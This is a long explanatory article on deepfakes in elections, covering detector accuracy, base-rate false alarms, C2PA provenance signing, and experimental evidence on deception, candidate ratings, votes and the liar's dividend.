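Compression removes some of what detectors look for. A video encoder divides each picture into blocks, describes every block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. If it rounds to the nearest 10, a faint pattern with a strength of 4 becomes 0 and disappears. Platforms often compress a video again when somebody uploads it, including when people repost downloaded copies. The rounding also adds blocky patterns to both genuine and fake clips.

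Agarwal and colleagues tested how compression affected an older detector that relied on fine detail in single frames. Its AUC for face swaps of Obama fell from 0.84 to 0.71 when they compressed the videos more heavily. Lin and colleagues found that further compression made little difference to most detectors on their political clips. This offers limited reassurance, because social media platforms had already compressed those clips and the detectors' scores were low to begin with.

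Detectors can also fail on fakes from unfamiliar generators. A detector learns whatever separates the fakes from the genuine clips in its training material, which may be a flaw specific to one program. The same older detector had never trained on lip-sync, and it scored 0.50 on lip-synced videos of Obama. All the detectors in Shykula and colleagues' comparison had trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, but they were tested on scenes in which no original face existed.

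Training detectors on newer fakes helps. Two of Chandra and colleagues' open-source detectors were on average about 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models than on other videos. After further training on part of the new collection, the gap was about 5%. But someone has to collect and label the new fakes first, and they won't include clips made with generators released later.

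Debate footage can be harder to check because a split screen may show a swapped candidate beside a genuine one. Most detectors assume that a video is altered throughout or not at all, so accuracy was 31% lower on videos in which only some of the faces were fake. A program that scored the two faces 0.9 and 0.1 and averaged them would return an uninformative 0.5.

### Flagging 1,080 clips to find 90 fakes

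Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if fakes were rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 clips after a debate and 100 of them are fake. The detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds, so it catches 90 of the fakes. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 genuine clips, which is 990. The share of flagged clips that are fake is

90 / (90 + 990) = 8.3%

More than nine in ten of the 1,080 flagged clips are genuine, so a platform that removed them all would delete eleven genuine clips for every fake. The 8,920 clips that pass include ten fakes.

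A detector's false-alarm rate matters most in checking a suspect clip. The detectors that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested were meant to flag 5% of genuine footage but flagged between 10.6% and 15.1% of genuine political clips. If 100 of 10,000 clips were fake, a detector with a 10.6% false-alarm rate that caught every fake would still raise 1,049 false alarms, and only 8.7% of the clips it flagged would be fake.

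The same detector's flags are much more reliable if someone has already sorted the clips. If a newsroom submits only clips it has reason to doubt, and half of those are fake, 90% of the flagged clips are fake. This is one reason a detector can be useful to a fact-checker but a poor choice for automatic removal.

Running a second, equally accurate test on the 1,080 flagged clips would also help. If its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag 81 of the fakes and 99 of the genuine clips, raising the share of fakes among the flagged clips to 45%. But two detectors' errors are seldom independent, because poor picture quality can cause errors in both. Comparing the clip with the broadcast is a better second check because it doesn't rely on traces of editing.

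### Finding the same minute

A fact-checker can most easily start by searching the debate transcript for a sentence from the clip, finding when it was said, and playing the broadcast from a little earlier. Chandra and colleagues' labellers used a similar method, searching for quotations and matching pictures, then comparing the posts with full-length originals where they could.

Comparing the clip with the original broadcast gives different results for different fakes. With a face swap, the broadcast has the same words and gestures but a different face. With lip-sync, the new sentence isn't in the transcript, so the fact-checker has to search the footage for the moment with the same nods and hand movements. A fully generated clip matches no part of the broadcast. The comparison can also expose a cheapfake that a deepfake detector would pass, such as an answer with its second half cut off.

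Footage from other cameras can help check a clip that shows something the main broadcast didn't. If a video supposedly filmed from the audience shows a candidate sneering, the candidate's head and hands should still move at the same instants as in the broadcast. If the broadcast used a continuous split screen, it usually provides a second view of the face too.

Checking a clip against the broadcast or the transcript fails for moments that were never on air, so someone can claim that a fake comes from a commercial break or from a microphone that the candidate thought was off. A similar problem arises during the debate itself when microphones are muted, because the transcript won't include what a candidate muttered. Viewers are poor judges of such material. In Groh and colleagues' second experiment, the genuine video that people most often took for a fake showed Obama talking to the Russian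 president, Dmitry Medvedev, near a microphone that was still on.

A match proves only that the clip is faithful to the recording. A clip from John Reid's debate with the synthetic Ghazala Hashmi would match the full video, even though Hashmi never took part.

A debate clip may take only minutes to check, but someone has to notice it first, and the correction then has to reach people who have already seen the clip. The fake announcement that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn circulated for hours before Meta removed it, although any newsroom could have called her campaign. A local debate may not even have a transcript to search.

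### Signing the broadcast

A provenance record could make the comparison automatic. The main open standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record is attached to the file and lists who produced it, when, and how it was later edited. It also contains a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.

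The producer then signs the record with a private key, a number that only the producer has. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm the signature, and a certificate links that key to a named organisation. To check a clip, a program calculates the hash again, compares it with the one in the record, and verifies the signature. If someone has swapped the face, the hashes don't match, and that person can't sign a new record in the producer's name without the private key.

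A live debate has no finished file to sign, so the broadcaster could divide the feed into pieces of a few seconds, as internet streaming already does, and sign each piece together with its time and the hash of the previous piece. A viewer's program could then detect altered or missing pieces. If several networks share a feed, the organisation that produces it could sign first, and each network could add a record of its own captions and logo.

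A twenty-second extract from a signed programme is a new file with a new hash, so it needs a new record. An editing program that supports the standard can write one that lists the original as the source and the cut as an edit. If the program doesn't support the standard, the extract has no valid record.

Compressing an upload also changes the pixels, so the old hash no longer matches, and many platforms discard the attached data anyway. To preserve the record of origin, the platform would have to verify it on arrival and sign its own compressed copy. Otherwise the broadcaster's signature covers the version on its own website, but most people see an unsigned copy on social media. Fact-checkers can still use the signed version as a reference copy of certain origin.

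A missing record is therefore almost no help in judging whether a clip is fake. The clip could just as well be a genuine extract that lost its record as it was passed on, or a phone video that never had one. Lin and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, that people who get used to labels on AI-made material may start to trust whatever has no label.

Records can also identify a fake, if its maker cooperates. Groh and colleagues made deepfakes of Trump and Biden and attached signed records that mark them as AI-generated. They also published the false transcripts, so that anyone who searched for the words would find them listed as fake even if a copy of the deepfake had lost its record.

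These checks only help viewers who use them. If a platform puts the record behind a small icon, most people will probably miss it, much as they could miss the label in the corner of the Talarico video. A signature also authenticates only the recording, not what people write about it. A signed broadcast would have confirmed that the pictures of Kamala Harris's earrings were real without disproving the claim about hidden earphones.

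## Do faked videos change what voters think of a candidate?

A voter who sees a fake debate clip may believe it, may like the candidate less and may vote differently. If enough voters change their votes, a different candidate wins. Evidence for one of these four outcomes doesn't establish the others, though people often cite it as if it did. Someone can recognise a clip as fake and still think less of the candidate. A supporter who believes a false report that the candidate has withdrawn may stay at home on election day but like the candidate as much as ever.

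Most experiments measure what viewers believe or how much they like the candidate, often within minutes of watching the clip. A few ask people how they would vote. The effect on how people actually vote is much harder to measure, and the evidence from real elections consists mainly of counts of fakes and arguments about particular cases.

### Believing the clip

Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether a faked video deceives people better than the same lie in an older format. They surveyed 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024), a summary from Washington University in St. Louis. Participants looked at an imitation Facebook feed with real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as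 a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. The video deceived 42% of people, no more than the text (42%) or the audio (44%). The summary doesn't name the technique used to make the video or give a separate result for the skit.

In a second experiment, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. The hardest to judge was a debate clip in which Hillary Clinton appears to make an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, and only 21% got it right. The easiest was a clip of Donald Trump announcing his resignation before the election, which 89% identified correctly. Lucas concludes that the more controversial the event in a deepfake, the less people believe it, which limits its power to cause a scandal.

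A faked debate clip can hurt a candidate without showing anything scandalous. If it showed the candidate calmly supporting the closure of a particular hospital, viewers could believe it, and the candidate could lose votes in that town.

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025) reports that information about deepfakes and reminders to think about accuracy only sometimes reduced the effects, and only somewhat.

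### Experiments that changed only the face

In *Demographic Feature Isolation for Bias Research using Deepfakes* (2022), Haut, Wohn and colleagues tested a face swap on a speaker who was not a politician. They took a thirty-second video of a South Asian man truthfully describing a picture and used DeepFaceLab to give him a white person's face. His voice, words, gestures and clothes stayed the same. Of the 437 people who saw the original, 70.25% thought he was telling the truth, compared with 66.81% of the 467 who saw the swap.

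A gap of 3.4 percentage points between groups of this size could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 2.6. A huge effect is therefore unlikely, but one large enough to matter in an election is still possible.

Haut and colleagues also trained CycleGAN on 4,000 portraits and used it to make a Black man in a photograph look white. Participants heard the same recording with either picture. The speaker was believed by 70.47% of those who saw the original and 71.60% of those who saw the altered version. The team had also tried to train CycleGAN on people from their video collection, but those people wore headsets and sat in front of different backgrounds.

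The participants didn't know the speaker, who was describing a picture. Voters associate a candidate's face with a party and a record, so a face swap could change how they interpret the same promise about taxes. Or they might recognize the voice and realize at once that the video is fake. We can't tell from these results which is more likely.

Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Face/Off*, used famous faces. They told 436 people about six film remakes, two of which didn't exist. Everyone read a short description of each film, and for three of the six they also watched a clip. The clips of the invented remakes were face swaps that film fans had posted online. The team then asked whether people had seen or heard of each remake:

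| Invented remake | Remembered after a description and a face-swap clip | Remembered after a description alone |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shining* with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie | 40% | 39% |
| *The Matrix* with Will Smith | 39% | 45% |
| *Indiana Jones* with Chris Pratt | 42% | 44% |
| *Captain Marvel* with Charlize Theron | 75% | 70% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. A sentence was enough to produce the false memory, and the face swap added nothing measurable.

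The study set a low standard for a memory, counting anyone who said they had heard of the remake. When later told that some of the films might be invented, participants rated the false ones at only about 30 on a scale from 0 (definitely not real) to 100 (definitely real).

The experiment gives reason to doubt that face swaps of candidates have a special power over memory. But its results may not carry over to politics, because film studios often remake old films with new stars, while nobody expects one candidate to appear with the other's face. People may also resist a story about a politician they support more than they would a story about *The Matrix*. Finally, Murphy and colleagues didn't ask whether participants liked Will Smith less afterwards.

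### Liking the candidate less

For *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020) made a five-second deepfake of a leading Dutch Christian Democrat. They used lip-sync and a synthetic voice, training the networks on about 25 hours of video and 12 hours of speech. In the clip, the politician says, "as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it." In October 2019, the team showed 278 people either the deepfake or the genuine clip, then asked them to rate him from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, such as honesty and competence.

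| Group | People (deepfake / genuine) | Rating after the deepfake | Rating after the genuine clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 144 / 133 | 4.31 | 4.62 |
| Had not voted for his party | 107 / 109 | 4.12 | 4.54 |
| Had voted for his party | 36 / 24 | 4.89 | 4.95 |
| Had voted for his party and prayed at least weekly | 14 / 10 | 4.72 | 5.43 |

Overall, the deepfake lowered his rating by 0.31 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings typically vary). His party's rating didn't fall significantly.

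The claim that targeted deepfakes are especially harmful comes from the last row. Dobber and colleagues expected the joke to do more damage if a campaign sent it only to Christians, a practice called microtargeting. Christians as a whole didn't react more strongly, and ratings fell significantly among non-religious participants instead. The large drop of 0.71 points appeared only among very religious people who had voted for the party.

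The finding about targeting rests on only 24 people, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of 0.1. The paper counts the drop as significant because it uses a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. The finding is worth testing in a larger study, but it is poor evidence about how well targeting works.

The study's date also matters, because almost three quarters of the people who saw the deepfake had never heard of deepfakes. Of the 84 who found the clip less than credible, only 12 suggested that someone had manipulated it, although Dobber and colleagues compare its mouth movements to those of a ventriloquist's dummy.

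Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a larger experiment in which Michael Hameleers and colleagues questioned more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over about a week in 2021. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi seems to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate politician Sybrand Buma gives an extreme speech against immigrants. Voice actors supplied the words, and Petrova doesn't name the technique that altered the pictures.

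People found the fakes far less believable than genuine speeches, but they still rated both politicians lower after watching the fakes. A fact-check made people believe the clip even less but did nothing to repair the politician's reputation. Perhaps some viewers were only fairly sure that the clip was fake and marked the politician down to be safe. Or an unpleasant speech may leave a bad impression even when viewers don't believe it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

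Most of the damage to Pelosi's image was gone by the end of the week. Americans who watched the fake video twice thought even less of her, though they didn't find it any more believable. The video also didn't persuade anyone to support the riot.

The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters, whereas in the Dutch lip-sync experiment, past voters for the party had hardly reacted. The difference may come from the clips, since a bad joke is easier to forgive than a complete change of sides. Supporters' ratings may also have fallen most partly because people who already give a politician the lowest rating can't go any lower.

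Neither experiment shows that video does more harm than a written lie. Barari, Lucas and Munger did compare the two, and their fake video made people feel worse about Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or an ordinary attack ad did.

### What people say about their vote

Murphy's team later turned from films to politics in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025). A first-year student used easily available online tools to fake scandals about two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, and the team showed 443 people one of the scandals as video, synthetic audio or text. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text misinformation* that 6% falsely remembered the event after reading about it, 14% after the audio or the homemade video, and 25% after a better video from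 a paid service. Neither account specifies whether the student used face swaps for the videos.

The effect on voting intentions was less consistent. Hedrih reports that the paid video reduced people's willingness to vote for Harris by 23% and that the largest reduction, 31%, came from the audio alone, while the fakes of McDonald had no effect. (The paper's abstract puts the largest reduction at up to 20%.) Participants rated how far they agreed that they would vote for the politician, so the percentages seem to describe a fall in that rating, not the share of voters he lost.

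A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. But the researchers had already told them which story was false, so this shows only that a thorough correction works. The effects of such fakes may still last when nobody corrects them.

KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports on an experiment in which a Utah Valley University team showed 632 people deepfake videos, made with an unnamed technique, and asked how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure. The deepfakes were as persuasive as real media. But opinions on a fictional measure should be easier to change than opinions on a candidate, because nobody has supported the measure for years or heard the arguments against it.

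### Does a fake hurt the campaign that makes it?

The AI-made attack ads of the 2026 midterms could have backfired by putting voters off the attacker. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, tested for this effect in three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. People disliked deceptive uses of AI, but a party that used AI to deceive lost no significant support among its own voters, its opponents or independents. Instead, people became more willing to back strict regulation, even a general ban on developing AI. A campaign may therefore lose little support by using a fake, even if the fake doesn't help it much.

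FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) argues that the ads could also backfire by making voters doubt more credible ones. It cites a test by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, which added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos and found that voters trusted the labelled videos less. FiftyPlusOne suggests that an AI-made video of Talarico singing about gender might therefore make voters doubt that he holds those views, even when a more credible ad attributes them to him.

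Labeling a deepfake may keep it from hurting a candidate, but in the experiment with Pelosi and Buma, people disbelieved the clips and still liked the politicians less. Voters also have to see the label. In Ken Paxton's ad with the altered Bible, it appears twenty seconds in (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*).

Strategists and experts quoted by The Express Tribune thought the ads were effective. The study cited in support found that people struggle to identify deepfakes and that the fakes affect their opinions, but these findings do not show that the fakes change votes.

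### The Slovak recording

Slovakia's 2023 election is the standard example of a deepfake that supposedly changed a result. The fake was an audio recording in which Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote, with no face swap or other altered images. Exit polls put his party, Progressive Slovakia, narrowly ahead, but Robert Fico's party, Smer, won by about 23% to 18%. That reversal can make the recording look like the cause.

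The exit polls are weak evidence that the recording moved a large number of votes. Voters answered them just after voting, when they had already had two days to hear the recording, so the polls should have picked up most of any large change. The gap between the exit polls and the count needs another explanation, such as Smer voters being less willing to answer.

The size of the defeat is another problem for the claim that the recording decided the election. Slovaks cast about three million votes, so a five-point lead is about 150,000. To create it, the recording would have had to move about 75,000 people straight from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or make 150,000 Progressive Slovakia voters stay at home or choose another party. Nobody has measured a shift of this kind. Fico also needed coalition partners, so coming first didn't by itself make him prime minister.

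The researchers Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in 2024 that the excitement about the deepfake drew attention away from the conditions that had made many Slovaks receptive to pro-Russian disinformation, such as low trust in institutions. None of these objections proves that the recording had no effect. It may have lost Šimečka some votes, but we can't tell how many from the election result.

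### Counting fakes in later elections

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 political deepfakes from the 2024 elections and concluded that people had exaggerated the threat. Many of the deepfakes weren't meant to deceive, and ordinary editing could have produced much the same result as those that were. Since then, American campaigns have started using AI-made ads on a large scale, and fully generated video has improved, so the findings may not describe current elections.

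*AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* (Gonzales and Chua, 2025) reports that fact-checkers found 35 altered items during the campaign for the May 2025 election in the Philippines. Of these, 11 were probably deepfakes and 24 were simpler fakes, or cheapfakes. Ten of the 11 probable deepfakes had manipulated audio and nine had manipulated video. Gonzales and Chua mention face swapping among the techniques but don't say how many items used it. Fact-checkers choose what to check, so the proportions might differ among all the fakes in circulation.

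*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely AI-made images were seen. A detector run on the images in 187,778 posts from the week of the April 2025 election flagged 5.9% as AI-made. On X, the flagged images received 0.5% of all views, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%. The detector had missed about a fifth of the fakes in an earlier test, so the true share of AI-made images was probably somewhat higher.

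Livernoche and colleagues found one exception to the low interest in political fakes. Realistic invented scenes that could pass for news pictures were rare but got more views than most of the others. A fake debate clip would most resemble these. However, the study covered only still images, and view counts don't measure what viewers thought or did next.

Evidence from Hungary's 2026 election is less reassuring. Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, wrote that no other EU country had seen so many deepfakes from people in government. It concluded from a survey a few weeks before the vote that the deepfakes had a massive impact on the campaign. A survey can show that many people noticed the videos, but it can't reliably show whether the videos changed their votes, because people are poor judges of what influenced them.

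### Small effects and close races

Research on ordinary campaigning is the best reason to expect small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 randomised experiments with political ads and found small effects whatever the message, the sender or the audience. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in US general elections, and their best estimate of the persuasive effect was zero, according to Dobber and colleagues. Most voters in such elections already know which party they prefer, and they hear from both sides for months, so a faked clip is one of many messages that reach them.

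Experiments also tend to show a message at its strongest, because participants have to look at it and answer questions straight away. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, give an idea of how much weaker the effect can be under other conditions, although they studied chatbots, not videos. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion on an economic policy by 21 percentage points. A chatbot that covertly argued the same way whenever the subject came up over eight weeks moved it by the equivalent of 1 point.

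People who worry more about deepfakes reply that the averages leave out the dangerous cases. The damage to Pelosi and Buma mostly faded within a week, so a clip released in the summer is less worrying than one released the evening before the vote, when people cast their ballots before the damage fades. Repeated exposure is another concern, though the evidence is thin. A second viewing hurt Pelosi further, but the eight-week chatbot experiment suggests that the effects of repeated exposure don't simply add up.

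The concern about local races seems the strongest, because a few switched votes can decide them. If 2,000 of the 10,000 voters in a council race see a fake debate clip and 2% of them switch to the opponent, 40 people change their vote. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the gap moves by 80 votes, and some council races are closer than that. In a national race with 10 million voters, if 1% see a clip and 2% of those switch, the gap moves by 4,000 votes, or 0.04 percentage points.

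(The figures are invented, including the 2%. Local voters may be easier to move, since they often know little about the candidates, but a fake about a council race may also reach far fewer than a fifth of them.)

Most of the experiments also tested only clips that make a politician look bad. Studies of how much voters like a politician can't measure the effect of a fake withdrawal announcement, such as the one in the Catherine Connolly video.

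### Measuring an effect on votes

The cleanest method would be to show a fake to randomly chosen voters before a real election and compare their votes with everyone else's. Deceiving voters in this way would be unethical, and the experiment would have to be enormous. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = 2 × 7.85 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the candidate's share of the vote and *d* is the change the researchers want to detect. The number 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a candidate at 50% and a change of one percentage point, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.0001, or about 39,000 people in each group. With about 140 in each group, as in the Dutch lip-sync experiment, researchers could reliably detect only a change of about 17 points or more in the vote.

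Researchers can instead compare places where many people saw a real fake with places where few did. Suppose a candidate's support falls from 48% to 45% in the first group of towns and from 50% to 49% in the second. The estimated effect is

(45 − 48) − (49 − 50) = −2 points

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the fake, support would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That could easily be wrong, because platforms tend to show an attack on a candidate to people who already dislike that candidate, and support in their towns may have been falling anyway.

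Platforms could help researchers by releasing records of how many people in each area saw a clip, and when. Platforms sometimes test a new feature by changing what a random group of users sees. If a fake spread during such a test and reached one group much more than the other, researchers could compare the groups almost as they would in a proper experiment. In the United States, they could match the users to public records of who voted, with suitable privacy protection, and measure whether the fake kept people from voting. Those records don't show whom anyone voted for, so researchers would still need surveys or results by polling district to measure an effect on the choice of candidate.

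Researchers can also compare ballots cast before a clip appeared with those cast afterward. The clip can't have affected the early ballots, so a sudden drop in the candidate's support among later voters might be due to it. But early and late voters differ in every election, so researchers would need to compare the gap with the one in previous years.

A campaign could test openly labelled deepfake ads itself by randomly choosing which areas see the AI-made ad and which see an ordinary ad with a narrator reading the same words. Comparing the official results in those areas would show whether the faked candidate changed more votes than the narrator did.

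## Do faked videos weaken trust in genuine ones?

Suppose a candidate blunders badly in a debate, and a faked clip from the same evening is also circulating. A voter can believe the fake, dismiss the genuine blunder as fake, or decide there's no way to know. Researchers have to measure deception, disbelief and uncertainty separately, because a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, distrusting every video protects a voter from fakes but also keeps them from learning anything from genuine footage.

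### Uncertain viewers in Britain

In an early experiment on this question, published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 British people Jordan Peele's lip-synced deepfake of Barack Obama. One group saw only the four seconds in which Obama seems to call Donald Trump a "dipshit". A second group saw the first 26 seconds, and a third saw the whole video, in which Peele appears and reveals that it is fake. The researchers then asked everyone whether Obama had ever called Trump that.

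| Version | "Yes" (deceived) | "I don't know" (uncertain) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26 seconds | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Whole video, with the explanation | 16.9% | 27.5% |

Overall, the video deceived 16% of people and left 33.2% uncertain. Cutting out the explanation made no clear difference to the first figure but raised the second by eight or nine points. (Some people may have answered "I don't know" because nobody can know what Obama says in private. But that should apply equally to all three groups, so it doesn't explain the gap.)

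Vaccari and Chadwick also asked how much people trusted political news on social media, with four possible answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". They then estimated a path from the fake to lower trust in two steps. Seeing a version without the explanation raised the share of uncertain people by 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points. Uncertain people's trust was 0.175 points lower than that of other people who had started with the same level of trust. The effect along the whole path is the product:

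0.085 × (−0.175) = −0.015

That is about what would happen if 15 people in 1,000 moved down by one answer.

The experiment is good evidence that a deepfake can leave people unsure, because chance decided who saw which version. It is poor evidence that a deepfake reduces trust in the news. Nobody was randomly assigned to be uncertain, so even after taking earlier trust into account, some other trait, such as general caution, could make a person both answer "I don't know" and become less trusting. The part of the deepfake's effect on trust that didn't run through uncertainty was +0.005, so the groups differed by only about 0.01 points overall, far too little for a sample of this size to distinguish from zero. Every group also saw a deepfake, and Peele's explanation may have reassured the people who heard it.

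### When politicians call genuine evidence fake

When people are unsure what is real, a politician can benefit from calling genuine evidence fake. This benefit is called the *liar's dividend*. *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* notes that supporters can also make the claim on the politician's behalf. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) recounts that in January 2021 some of Trump's supporters suggested that a video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake, even though he had shared it himself. In September 2025 Trump himself said that a video of items thrown from the White House was AI-generated, after his own team had indicated that it was real, according to an Associated Press headline that Cakiroglu and colleagues cite.

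Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022 to test whether such claims work. Each participant learned of a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two from each party and none still in office. Most read about the remark, but in two experiments some watched the genuine video instead.

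The politician then either stayed silent or called the story fake in a statement written by the researchers. In one version of the statement, the politician stressed how hard it has become to know what is true. In the other, the politician tried to rally supporters by accusing political opponents of a smear.

Both versions raised support for the politician when used against a written report, by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44% of readers opposed a politician who stayed silent, while 32% to 34% opposed one who called the story fake. Even people from the other party became somewhat more favourable.

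When the scandal was on video, three of the four tests found no clear gain in support for politicians who called it fake. The exception came in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. Elections had also just taken place, which may have made people more partisan, and the participants came from a different survey platform. Schiff and colleagues can't tell which of these differences mattered. They also note that a politician accused in writing only had to deny the story, while one caught on video had to claim the video was a deepfake, which may be harder to believe.

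It's also unclear how much the liar's dividend depends on deepfakes. In one of the experiments with written reports, calling the report fake won the politician 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologizing, but not significantly more than a plain denial, which politicians could use long before anyone could fake a video. A further experiment showed that fact-checking can eliminate the gain.

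### Does video still protect against the lie?

All five experiments were over by the end of 2022, before realistic generated video became common. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel ran another with 182 people in Germany, mostly students (*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). They asked participants to watch one of two genuine clips of American state politicians with slurred speech, and to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

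| | After the apology | After the deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, first politician (1 to 7) | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, second politician | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Was the video manipulated? First politician (1 = no, 4 = undecided, 7 = yes) | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Was the video manipulated? Second politician | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The politician was rated clearly higher after lying than after apologizing, even though the evidence was on video. But the experiment had no condition in which the politician stayed silent. An apology confirms wrongdoing, so it may have lowered the ratings more than the lie raised them. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that the belief that the video was manipulated accounts for 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap in leadership ratings, about a sixth, which would fit that explanation.

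They also suggest that familiarity may explain the difference from the American results. Participants in the earlier experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have encountered before. The German participants were unlikely to know the politicians or the clips. If so, video protects against the lie mainly when people have already seen the video.

The older finding is therefore less secure, but the German experiment doesn't overturn it. Overturning it would require current video and a comparison with a politician who says nothing.

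A case from Sudan shows that calling a genuine recording fake can fail to persuade people outside an experiment. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol declared that a leaked recording of him and two other men was AI-generated, although investigations showed it to be authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, sorted 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of the statement, while two replies (1.9%) accepted it.

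Many of the doubters argued that AI couldn't have produced the inside jokes, the local slang or the voices talking over one another. That was a reasonable argument in 2023, but it gets weaker with every new voice-cloning program. Others simply pointed to Ardol's reputation. (The most popular replies aren't a sample of the public, and this was audio, not video.)

Mohamed also looked at replies to an AI-generated recording in which Sudan's army chief seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Most people rejected that one too, but only about a tenth of their reasons involved AI. They more often attacked the person who had posted it or defended the army. People seem to have reached the right answer both times largely by asking whose side the recording helped, which won't always work.

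### Warnings that make people doubt a real debate

The obvious defence is to warn people that deepfakes exist. Ternovski and colleagues tested a warning placed directly above a video. The warning was that computer scientists are increasingly worried about deepfakes, which can convincingly show people saying things they never said.

In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the genuine recording. The others saw a face swap made with an autoencoder, which laid the actor's face from another speech over his face in this one. The warning raised the share of people who identified the face swap as a deepfake from 24.2% to 35.4%, but it also made people who saw the genuine recording more suspicious, and it didn't help people tell the two apart. The test was hard because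 swapping a man's face for his own leaves very little to notice.

In the second experiment, everyone watched genuine footage of a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney, then running for governor of Massachusetts, promises to protect a woman's right to choose. The 1,925 participants included in the analysis all knew that Romney was a Republican, so the promise would have surprised many of them. Those who saw the warning above the clip were more likely to think it was a deepfake. The warning also affected what they thought Romney's position was.

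Viewers may take a warning placed right above a clip as a hint about that clip, so an article about deepfakes read a week earlier could well have a smaller effect. Romney is also an unusual Republican, and people may react differently to other Republicans. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that voters can disbelieve a real debate answer even when nobody has faked anything.

When fakes are rare and a warning makes people more suspicious of every clip, most of the extra clips they reject are genuine.

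### Fakes that work on people who know they are fake

A more precise warning would name the particular video. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on how much influence a video keeps after such a warning. In the video used for the first two, an actor plays a local official who is secretly filmed in a bar admitting to taking a bribe. The researchers used DeepFaceLab to swap another actor's face onto his. They also kept the genuine recording and made a control version in which slot machine noise covers the incriminating words.

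In the second experiment, 275 participants rated whether the official was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 for "impossible to say".

| Warning before the video | Guilt: face swap | Guilt: genuine video | Is it fake? Face swap | Is it fake? Genuine video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
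| "This video is a deepfake" | 0.62 | 1.29 | 1.88 | 0.97 |

People who saw the control version rated his guilt at −0.29. The face swap raised that rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the effect.

The general warning made people much less willing to rely on the video, even when it was genuine, but no more likely to call it fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such warnings.

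The bottom row is also relevant to the liar's dividend. When the researchers falsely told people that the genuine confession was a deepfake, its influence on the guilt rating fell by roughly a third. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, so these proportions are rough. In the third experiment, an actor played a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat. The same false warning had no clear effect on belief in that genuine video.

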